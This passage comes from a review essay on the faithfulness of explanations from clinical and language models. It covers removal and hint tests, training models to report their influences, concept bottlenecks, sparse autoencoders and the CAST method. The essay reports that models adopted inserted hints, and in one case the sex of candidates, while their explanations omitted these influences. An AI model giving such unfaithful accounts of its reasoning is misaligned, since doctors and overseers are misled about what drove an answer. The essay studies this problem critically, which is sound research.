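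They also report that removing the quoted passages corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and take this as likely evidence that the model's reasons are unfaithful. That inference is doubtful. ChatGPT got only eight questions wrong, so its correction rate is based on very few cases. Its overall accuracy also fell slightly after the removals. And if removing a passage corrects a wrong answer, the passage did affect that answer, probably by misleading the model.

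Their other main experiment is more convincing. They added a line to each question saying that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. In a hospital, an earlier doctor's suspected diagnosis could act as a similar hint, and the model might then present that diagnosis as an independent conclusion.

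### Cited concepts in 150 examination questions

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, from September 2026, applied the removal test to medical concepts. It gave 150 MedQA questions to each of six models, which answered and cited five concepts per question. The researchers then removed the explicit mention of one concept at a time and asked the question again. A concept counted as causal if the answer changed, so a model whose answer changed after three of the five removals scored 0.60.

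Overall, 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal by this rule, though the scores for the separate models average about 25%. The share was lowest for symptoms (19.2% of 156 concepts) and highest for anatomy (31.8% of 170). These counts are small given that 900 answers with five concepts each should have produced about 4,500 concepts, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the rest. Each of the two percentages has a margin of error of roughly six or seven points, so the ranking of the categories is much less certain than the finding that most cited concepts failed the test.

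The scoring rule has a more serious problem. Generative models often give different answers to the same question, and the rule counts any change as an effect of the removal. The paper doesn't report how often the answer would have changed with nothing removed, but another of its experiments gives a rough idea. The researchers asked each question ten times with a sampling setting that allows answers to vary:

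| Model | Runs that departed from the usual answer | Cited concepts scored as causal |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |

If the removal test used the same setting, chance could explain nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score but only a small part of MedGemma's. The paper's DiGeorge syndrome example also looks suspicious, because the researchers scored the syndrome as causal but the case as printed never mentions it. The model had inferred the diagnosis, so it is hard to see what they could have removed.

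### Consistent answers with changing reasons

The same study found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the fewer of its cited concepts were causal (a rank correlation of −0.47). Correct answers also scored lower on average than incorrect ones (0.21 against 0.40). The researchers suggest that a model can rely on a stable shortcut and then justify the answer with plausible medical language.

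Both patterns have simpler explanations. A model that gives two options similar probabilities will often change its answer after any edit, or with no edit at all, which raises its causal score. An easy question may contain several clues that are each sufficient, so removing one doesn't change the answer, as when a note mentions a diagnosis repeatedly. The correlation therefore doesn't show that consistent answers come with worse reasons, only that consistency isn't evidence of good ones.

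The lists of concepts are better evidence for the same conclusion. MedGemma gave its usual answer in 96% of runs, but the concepts it cited had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.07 between runs. This variation occurs without any retraining. If the answer stays the same while the cited reasons keep changing, any one list is probably a poor account of what produces the answer. Different models also agreed on 81% of answers, but the concepts they cited had an average similarity of 0.09. Some of the apparent disagreement may come from wording, since "cardiac anomalies" and "congenital heart defect" would count as different concepts unless the software matched them.

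### Comparing effects with mentions

A careful test should ask each question many times and look both for influential concepts that the explanations omit and for cited concepts that have no influence. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) does this by calculating two numbers for every concept in a question.

The first is the concept's causal effect. GPT-4o edits the question to change or remove the concept, and the researchers compare the model's answers before and after. If *p*(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y* and *p*′(*y*) is its probability after the edit, the effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

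effect = Σ *p*′(*y*) ln [*p*′(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

The effect is zero if the probabilities stay the same. If the edit shifts the probabilities of two answer options from 90/10 to 60/40, the effect is about 0.31.

The second number is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly mention the concepts with large effects, and negative if they mostly mention those with small effects.

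For the medical test, Matton and colleagues used 30 MedQA questions about individual patients and collected 50 responses to each version of a question, which makes chance changes much less of a problem than in a test with a single repeat. They also used a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts across questions. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the results don't show which of these models, all since replaced, was the most faithful.

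In one question, a 19-year-old cheerleader with signs of anorexia collapses at practice, and the model must choose the best long-term treatment. These are three of the nine concepts, with the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival ("alert and oriented") | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
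| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

Mental status had the largest effect of all the concepts, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it, so a doctor who read them would conclude that the patient's alertness played no part. Alertness could be sensible to consider when the options include both outpatient and in-patient therapy, so an unfaithful explanation can hide a good reason as well as a bad one. This evidence comes from a single question, though, and its faithfulness score of −0.27 has an interval from −0.75 to 0.22.

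### When removal changes the question

The usual objection to all these tests is that removing a concept can change the question and its right answer. Matton and colleagues give several examples from their own data. In one, an ultrasound shows a mass near the patient's ovary, and the model must identify the kind of cell "this adnexal mass" came from. Without the ultrasound result, the question refers to a mass that hasn't been mentioned. In another, the correct option depends on how many times a man stopped breathing during a sleep study. Without the count, nobody could work out the answer, so it would be reasonable for a model to change its answer.

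Other edits remove too much or too little. When GPT-4o removed one patient's vital signs, it also deleted his body mass index. It left "he" and "his" in the text when it removed another patient's sex. For a man with a heart attack, it listed "reason for the visit" and "symptoms" as separate concepts, but both consisted of the same chest pain, sweating and nausea, so an editor can't remove one without removing the other.

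These faults can make the measured effect too large or too small. An incoherent question may change the answer for reasons unrelated to the concept, while a leftover clue may hide a real effect. Afolabi and colleagues call their 10% a lower bound because removing one step at a time misses steps that matter only in combination. But the redaction marks could also have changed some answers by themselves, which would make 10% too high. Afolabi and colleagues recommend repeating the test with neutral placeholders.

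The objection most weakens the claim that a cited concept had no effect on the answer, because the rest of the question may contain enough evidence without it. It matters less when a coherent edit has a large effect and the explanations never mention the concept, because the other evidence in the question can't explain that result. Swapping details instead of deleting them keeps a question coherent. In an example outside medicine, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of trials, and still chose the woman in 70% after they swapped the candidates' sexes, but its explanations never mentioned sex. Adding a hint also avoids the objection, because the original question stays intact.

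### Training a model to report what it relied on

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) use added information of this kind to train models to report more accurately what information they used. They attach a right or wrong suggestion to a general-knowledge question and ask the model to end its answer by naming any information it relied on. To find out whether the suggestion mattered, they ask the question four more times without it. They count the suggestion as influential if the model adopted the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats, and as non-influential if the model never adopted it or gave the same answer in at least three repeats anyway. They leave out cases with exactly two matches.

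Balanced accuracy measures how well a model reports whether a suggestion influenced its answer. It averages the percentage of influential suggestions and the percentage of non-influential suggestions that the model reports correctly, so a model that always gives the same report scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them acknowledged between 1% and 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also reported being influenced by 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

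The training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses, replaces only the final report with the correct one, and fine-tunes the model on the result, without human labels. In four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. When the researchers shuffled the correct reports among the training examples, the score stayed at 0.50, so the improvement came from the measured effects and not from practice with the format. Training a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning didn't help the user, because the final report stayed at 0.50 even though the reasoning scored 0.74.

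The headline scores make the task look easier than it is. Always attributing the answer to the suggestion when the two agree would score 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion without being influenced by it. In the harder cases, where the answer and the suggestion agree, the three main trained models scored 0.74 to 0.82. The skill transferred only partly to kinds of information that weren't in the training data. Reports about notes in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) barely improved, from 0.62 to 0.63 for Qwen3-8B.

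None of the questions came from clinical notes. The method seems best suited to separate items that a hospital adds to the record, such as a guideline or a colleague's opinion, because software can remove them without damaging the rest. It would be harder to apply to a symptom in the middle of a note. Zhou and colleagues also caution that a report of "none" means only that removing the information would not have changed the answer. The information may still have had a role inside the model, and they do not claim that the model can observe its own workings.

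### Attribution scores retold by a language model

In another arrangement, one model makes the prediction, an attribution method scores the inputs, and a language model turns the scores into a report for the doctor. The language model did not make the prediction, so its report can be accurate only if the scores reflect what the first model used and the language model describes them correctly.

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, tested both steps on records of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, using test results rather than notes. The predictor estimated who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years, and Shapley values divided the prediction among six sources of evidence. Kamalov hid up to four of these (brain MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and a genetic test) and tried five ways of handling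 the missing data. On average, 12% to 23% of the total attribution went to tests that the predictor had not received.

Part of the credit given to absent tests may be legitimate, because the absence of a test can itself be informative, and Kamalov acknowledges that the measure can't separate legitimate credit from the rest. The credit also depends on the baseline. Replacing missing results with averages seemed to give absent tests no credit when the baseline was also the average, because the two inputs were identical.

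Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports, based on 40 of the patients. Three were small open models, which acknowledged 48% of the missing tests when the prompt didn't name them. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%, but it sometimes led the models to report a test as missing when every result was available. A template with a field for missing tests, which the model could fill in with "none", eliminated that error.

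Many reports also misstated the scores. In a sample of 50 reports from the open models, 27 contained at least one claim that reversed the direction of an effect or misstated a fact about the patient. The automatic checker caught none of them. Another language model drafted the error annotations and one physician confirmed them, which is weaker than two independent reviews. The fourth narrator, Claude Sonnet 5.5, made almost no errors of direction, so this problem may be less common with better narrators.

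Using a better model to write the reports can't supply information that the scores don't contain. The reports often included claims about whether a missing test would change the prediction, which doctors would want to know before ordering a scan. With the first three types of prompt, the open models' claims were correct in only 27% to 41% of cases, and Claude's were correct in 6% of cases with one of those prompts. Kamalov then checked each claim by restoring the hidden result and rerunning the predictor, and sent incorrect claims back for revision. Accuracy rose to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for Claude. But this check was possible only because every patient had had the test. For a patient who hasn't had the scan, a hospital could run the predictor on a range of possible results, but it couldn't know which one the scan would show.

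## Explanations built into the model

A post-hoc explanation of a model's prediction can always be wrong about the model. Rudin (2018) concludes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that hospitals and courts should not rely on such explanations. She wants developers to build models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules or the point scores that doctors already use. Models this simple often perform poorly on discharge summaries, so researchers have also tried to build part of the explanation into a neural network.

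### Rudin's argument

Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original model. A simpler explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and users can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation can match a model's outputs without showing which inputs the model uses. Rudin considers a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race in her data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well by using race. A judge who took the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly believe that the first model used race.

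Rudin also rejects the usual defence of complex models, that they are more accurate. She argues that the many equally good models behind the Rashomon effect probably include a simple one. COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of re-arrest, uses more than 130 factors but is about as accurate as three rules based on age, sex and past offences. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require developers to report how well interpretable models perform.

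The claim that explanations must be wrong seems too strong. It applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but an explanation of one prediction can be incomplete and still true. In the toy note, removing "sepsis" lowers the logit by exactly 0.5, whatever the model does with other notes. Rudin's point about matching outputs is harder to answer.

### Accuracy on long notes

Rudin makes her claim about accuracy mainly for structured data with meaningful features, but a discharge summary is neither structured nor divided into features. Findings from clinical notes vary by task. Logistic regression did about as well as a recurrent network on the five outcome tasks in Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace.

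In medical coding, by contrast, logistic regression performed worse than DR-CAML, a version of CAML whose training also uses the codes' descriptions. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) compared the two in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*. Of the eight codes each model ranked highest for a summary, logistic regression got 4.4 right on average and DR-CAML 5.6. Their F1 scores over all codes were 0.278 and 0.536. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, also describe a persistent trade-off between interpretability and performance in ICD coding. Coding probably differs from risk prediction because a risk score can add up many weak signs, while choosing among 9,000 codes depends on exact phrases and their context.

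Rudin recommends improving the features when data are messy. She worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York from records that included free-text repair tickets. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from inspecting the models and reprocessing the data. Hospitals could similarly extract diagnoses and findings from notes before fitting a simple model. However, this requires trusting the extraction software, and entity linkers have mistaken type 2 diabetes for a muscle disease.

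An explanation built into a model is not always faithful. The weights of a logistic regression explain its score exactly. CAML's attention weights are also part of the model, but they don't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. Even an exact explanation can describe bad reasoning, such as assigning the hypertension code because of the phrase "no history of hypertension".

### A simple copy of a coding model

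Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried to get both accuracy and a simple explanation by training a linear model to copy DR-CAML's predictions. Such a copy is called a surrogate or proxy. For each of the 8,922 codes, they fitted

log *p* ≈ *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

where *p* is DR-CAML's probability for the code, *x*ᵢ is the count of word *i* in the summary and *w*ᵢ is its learned weight. The fit minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Unlike LIME, the surrogate uses only real notes and has one list of weights per code, so it also shows which words matter for a code in general.

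The table shows how closely two linear models matched DR-CAML's outputs on new summaries. The logistic regression was trained on the hospital's codes, not on DR-CAML's outputs.

| Agreement with DR-CAML | Surrogate | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.794 | −0.195 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.608 | −0.135 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.995 | 0.936 |
| F1 for yes-or-no decisions | 0.416 | 0.353 |

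Wood-Doughty and colleagues call the surrogate "quite faithful", mostly because of its correlations and its area under the curve. A high area is easy to reach because almost all of the 8,922 codes are clearly wrong for any one patient, and even the logistic regression reached 0.936. On the decisions a coder would see, the surrogate agreed with DR-CAML only slightly better than a model that wasn't trained on DR-CAML's outputs. The researchers suggest this is partly because they applied a cut-off of 0.5 to scores that aren't true probabilities. They could have checked this by choosing the cut-off on separate data.

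They also reply to Rudin that no post-hoc explanation is perfectly faithful, so they recommend measuring how faithful it is and checking that both models agree on a prediction before using the surrogate to explain it. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't answer her example about race. Suppose "sepsis" and "vasopressor" always occur together and DR-CAML uses only "sepsis". The penalty on the surrogate's weights is the same however the credit is divided between the two words, so the surrogate could credit only "vasopressor" and still copy every prediction. Deleting the surrogate's top words and rerunning DR-CAML would reveal the mistake, but the paper compares only the two models' outputs.

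To measure plausibility, Wood-Doughty and colleagues took a 14-word passage from each of 99 summaries. A classifier trained on a physician's earlier annotations, rather than a clinician, rated the surrogate's passages as informative in 65 cases and DR-CAML's in 48. The classifier was right about 67% of the time. When the researchers allowed for its uncertainty, the 95% intervals overlapped (39 to 59 for the surrogate and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML).

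A more basic flaw is that the classifier cannot measure whether a passage matches a code. It is a logistic regression that receives a vector for the passage and a vector for the code's description, side by side, so it simply adds a score for one to a score for the other. If a passage about a broken hip scores higher than a passage about insulin for the hip fracture code, it will also score higher for the diabetes code. The 65 is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate finds support for the right code.

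The surrogate doesn't resolve the coincidence, unfaithfulness or instability objections when it is used to explain DR-CAML. The instability objection remains because retraining DR-CAML would change the predictions the surrogate has to copy. Wood-Doughty and colleagues point out that a sceptic could discard DR-CAML and use the surrogate alone, which would make its explanations exact. However, the predictions would be much less accurate than DR-CAML's. On average, only 3.9 of the surrogate's top eight codes were correct, fewer than for the logistic regression trained directly on the task.

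### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts and then makes its prediction from those scores. If the last step is linear, the logit is

*z* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*

where *c*₁ might be the score for acute kidney injury and *c*₂ the score for metastatic cancer. Madsen and colleagues explain that the original method trains the concept scores to match human labels while also training the final prediction. A doctor can read each concept's contribution, and *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) notes that users can also correct a wrong score and see how the prediction changes.

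Concept labels are hard to get because few hospitals have notes marked for hundreds of concepts. Text Bottleneck Models, an early version for ordinary text, used GPT-4 to label the concepts in each text. This took so many queries that the developers used only about 250 texts per dataset. *ShifaMind* (2026), a concept bottleneck for ICD-10 coding, trains its concept scores on pseudo-labels, which software generates without a person marking each note.

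Concept bottleneck models also require a choice of concepts. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024) warn in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* that the most predictive concepts may not match expert intuition. Their method finds several sets of concepts that explain the data and lets an expert choose among them. On health records, it recovered four of five predefined concepts without supervision. Because the expert chooses concepts that seem plausible, the explanation's plausibility is not evidence that the model is right. If the bottleneck works, though, the model does predict from the chosen concepts.

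A bottleneck can fail through leakage, where a concept score carries information about something other than the named concept. Suppose a model scores acute kidney injury at 0.90 in ordinary notes about the condition and at 0.93 when the note also contains a template used for dying patients. With a weight of 50, that difference adds 1.5 to the logit for death. The doctor sees a high score for kidney injury in both cases and has no reason to suspect the template. The final training can encourage leakage because extra information in the scores helps to predict death.

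Limiting each score to yes or no leaves less room for leakage but doesn't prevent it. *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations* (Roy, Zi and colleagues, 2023) assessed suicide risk in Reddit posts with the six conditions of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. A post that meets only "wish to be dead" gets the mildest label, and one that meets all six gets the label "attempt". The software decides whether a post meets a condition by comparing the similarity between the post's vector and the condition's vector with a learned threshold. Users agreed with 70% of its explanations, compared with 47% for other explanation methods.

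The explanations in this system use terms that clinicians know, and the rules produce the label. But Roy and colleagues chose the thresholds to get the final label right, without requiring each condition to be correct. A post could therefore be counted as meeting a condition because it resembles other posts with the same label. Their experiments used 235 posts whose labels experts had corrected and a separate set of posts about depression, neither of which contained clinical notes.

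Replacing each concept score with a vector usually makes a bottleneck more accurate, but *ShifaMind* points out that this weakens the part that people can inspect. It instead builds a representation from concepts and lets the encoder adjust how much each part of it counts, which keeps the concepts in the path to the prediction. However, the adjustment depends on how the encoder represents the note, so template text in the note could still double the influence of kidney injury without changing the evidence for it.

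Developers can look for leakage by replacing the model's concept scores with correct answers from clinicians. If the predictions get worse, the last step was probably using something other than the named concepts. Developers can also give this leftover information its own channel. Steerling-8B, the language model from Madsen and colleagues, adds up contributions from known concepts and an unknown part, so developers can measure how much of each logit the named concepts leave unexplained. The company reports average benchmark scores within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its training data was web text, code, mathematics and academic prose, so its accuracy on hospital notes is unclear.

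A concept bottleneck resolves the unfaithfulness objection for the step from concepts to prediction. A neural network still computes the concept scores from the note, and explaining that step requires the same attribution methods as before. The coincidence objection now applies to the concept names, because a score called "acute kidney injury" may respond to something that often accompanies the injury. A fixed list of concepts makes retrained models easier to compare, but two models can still divide the weight differently between concepts that usually occur together.

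### Sparse autoencoders and medical codes

Developers can also let the network supply the concepts and name them afterwards. The vectors in a BERT-type encoder typically have 768 entries, and a single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. One theory is that the network represents more features than it has entries by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these features. It rebuilds a token's vector *h* as

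*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

where *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and *f*ⱼ is its activation, which is never negative. Training minimizes the error of the reconstruction and forces most activations to zero, either with a penalty or by keeping only the largest ones. The list of directions is called a dictionary.

Wu and colleagues applied this to the coding model PLM-ICD, using MIMIC-III. Attention had highlighted the word "and" when the model assigned a code for postoperative wound infection. The dictionary showed that the vector for "and" contained a feature associated with wounds that fail to heal. This is another example of the mixing of vectors, and here the autoencoder gives a reason for a highlight that looks meaningless.

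To test the features, they subtracted *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ from the vectors of highlighted tokens and measured how the codes' probabilities changed. The probability of the most likely code fell by 0.837, and the changes in all other codes totaled 2.568. Removing the whole tokens gave 0.834 and 2.640, so the features were only slightly more precise than the tokens. Principal component analysis, a standard method without sparse features, was nearly as good as the features, at 0.834 and 2.628.

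In the paper's main result, the dictionary explained 91% of the stop words (words like "and") that attention had highlighted, compared with 37% for random directions. A stop word counted as explained if any of its strongly active features had the right code among its top ten. The published counts imply about 6,100 features in the dictionary and about 770 in the random version. Up to 3.5% of the features could be used for each word, or about 215 in the dictionary and 27 in the random version, so the dictionary may have had many more chances to succeed.

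Two medical experts also tried to spot a random token mixed in with four that strongly activated the same feature. They succeeded for 49% or 56% of features, depending on the type of autoencoder, and for 44% of random directions, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With 100 features of each kind, the difference between 49% and 44% could easily be chance. People can evidently often see a theme in random directions as well as in trained features.

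### How CAST works

An autoencoder trained on a finished model is another post-hoc method. Mu and Chen make it part of the model with CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), which removes features labelled as artifacts while the model learns to predict death within 30 days of discharge. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Find features.** Train an autoencoder on 200,000 MIMIC notes, using vectors from one layer of ClinicalBERT or Clinical-Longformer. The standard version has 8,192 features, of which 64 are active for each token.
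2. **Label them.** Show a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the ten passages where each feature is most active. It describes the feature, puts it in a category and judges whether it is related to mortality.
3. **Assign ICD-10 codes.** For diagnostic features, search the ICD-10 database with terms that the language model suggests. The language model may choose only from the codes the search returns, so it can't invent one.
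4. **Subtract artifacts.** Repeat the labelling three times. If all three runs call a feature a formatting or de-identification artifact that is unrelated to mortality, subtract its *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ from every token's vector. Then fine-tune the later layers on what remains.
5. **Score the features.** For each prediction, estimate how much every feature contributed to the logit.

Subtracting a feature is more selective than deleting text. If a separator's vector contains both a formatting feature and information about sepsis from nearby words, CAST can remove the formatting feature and keep the rest. It also keeps anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which protects useful medical information but could leave an unrecognized shortcut in place.

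The attribution score in the last step is a version of gradient × input. For feature *j*, it adds up over the tokens:

*A*ⱼ = Σₜ *f*ₜⱼ (*d*ⱼ · ∂*z*/∂*h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is token *t*'s vector after the subtraction. A positive score means the feature raised the predicted risk. The suppression is built into the model, but the scores are a post-hoc explanation and need the usual tests.

### Mortality results

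The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the standard version of CAST on Mu and Chen's 49,832 discharge notes. The tuned F1 uses the alarm threshold that worked best on separate validation notes.

| Encoder and layer | F1, ordinary / CAST | Tuned F1, ordinary / CAST | Area under the ROC curve, ordinary / CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.255 / 0.284 | 0.261 / 0.270 | 0.825 / 0.843 |
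| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.260 / 0.296 | 0.294 / 0.300 | 0.832 / 0.858 |
| Longformer, 8 | 0.203 / 0.304 | 0.279 / 0.309 | 0.856 / 0.852 |
| Longformer, 11 | 0.176 / 0.279 | 0.329 / 0.341 | 0.867 / 0.874 |

The gains are large at the default threshold and small after tuning. Mu and Chen ran significance tests for these four models and four with another type of autoencoder, and none of the eight had a significantly higher F1 after tuning. CAST apparently helps mostly by making the default threshold better suited to the model. It also significantly improved the ranking of patients in three of the table's four comparisons, so some of its benefit doesn't depend on the threshold.

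The paper also emphasizes better calibration, but CAST's estimated risks would need recalibrating before a doctor could use them. Training gave deaths extra weight, which tends to inflate the predicted risks. CAST's Brier scores in the main comparison ranged from 0.051 to 0.160, worse than the score of about 0.035 that a model would get by giving every patient the average risk.

Deleting the visible artifacts from the notes before training sometimes worked as well as CAST. With Longformer at layer 8, both methods gave an F1 of 0.304. Deletion gave less consistent results across the other models, and it does not produce scores for concepts.

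### Scores and labels

Mu and Chen checked the attribution scores on 30 notes by removing about 180 features per note, one at a time, rerunning the later layers, and comparing each change in the logit with the removed feature's score. The average rank correlation was 0.976, and the Pearson correlation was 0.935. This is good evidence that a score predicts the effect of removing its feature, and it is stronger than any evidence for the heatmaps in the clinical attention papers.

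The sizes of the scores are less accurate than their order, with an average relative error of 38%. This error matters because the agreement condition requires the predicted change to be close to the observed one. The check also covered only single features, so it could miss the joint effect of two features that both represent kidney failure. The validity condition is also a problem, because the later layers learned from vectors without the artifact features but not from vectors without the medical ones.

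The 0.976 figure does not measure whether the labels are correct. Swapping the labels "palliative care" and "acute kidney failure" would not change any score or the result of any removal. A large effect also does not show that a feature is a meaningful unit. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, removing random directions from highlighted tokens lowered the top code's probability by 0.845, as much as removing the learned features did, although it disrupted the other codes far more.

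Some of CAST's labels look wrong. The paper's main table lists "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, among the features that raise the predicted risk of death. An appendix describes the same feature as the worsening of existing symptoms or the appearance of new ones. Its example passage, "temp > 101.5, worsening pain, / drainage", reads like standard advice on when a patient should call the surgeon. The ICD-10 search returned codes for flare-ups of both COPD and myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. Restricting the choice to real codes does not guarantee that the chosen code fits the feature.

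In the appendix, the feature that pushes predictions most strongly towards death on average is a "soft" abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is a healthy finding, although its ICD-10 code is for abnormal bowel sounds. The main table omits this feature but includes acute kidney failure, whose average score is about a tenth as large (0.02 against 0.21). Someone who read only the main table would think the model's predictions made more medical sense than they do.

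Some evidence supports the labels as a group. Blocking features the language model had labelled as artifacts improved ClinicalBERT's performance, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made it worse. But the language model called 79% of the features in that layer mortality-related, which seems too generous to be very informative. Running it three times checks its consistency, but it could make the same mistake each time. Mu and Chen acknowledge that clinicians have not validated the labels. One way to do so would be to ask clinicians to use a label to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. Including random directions would show how often they succeed by chance.

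CAST therefore answers much of the unfaithfulness objection, at least for removing one feature at a time, but its labels are still open to the coincidence objection. It also doesn't resolve the instability objection, because every reported model used the same random seed. Features for independent walking lowered the predicted risk with all three types of autoencoder that Mu and Chen tried at layer 11 of ClinicalBERT, which is encouraging. But all three worked on the same pretrained encoder, and fine-tuning with a new seed could change how much the model relies on each feature.
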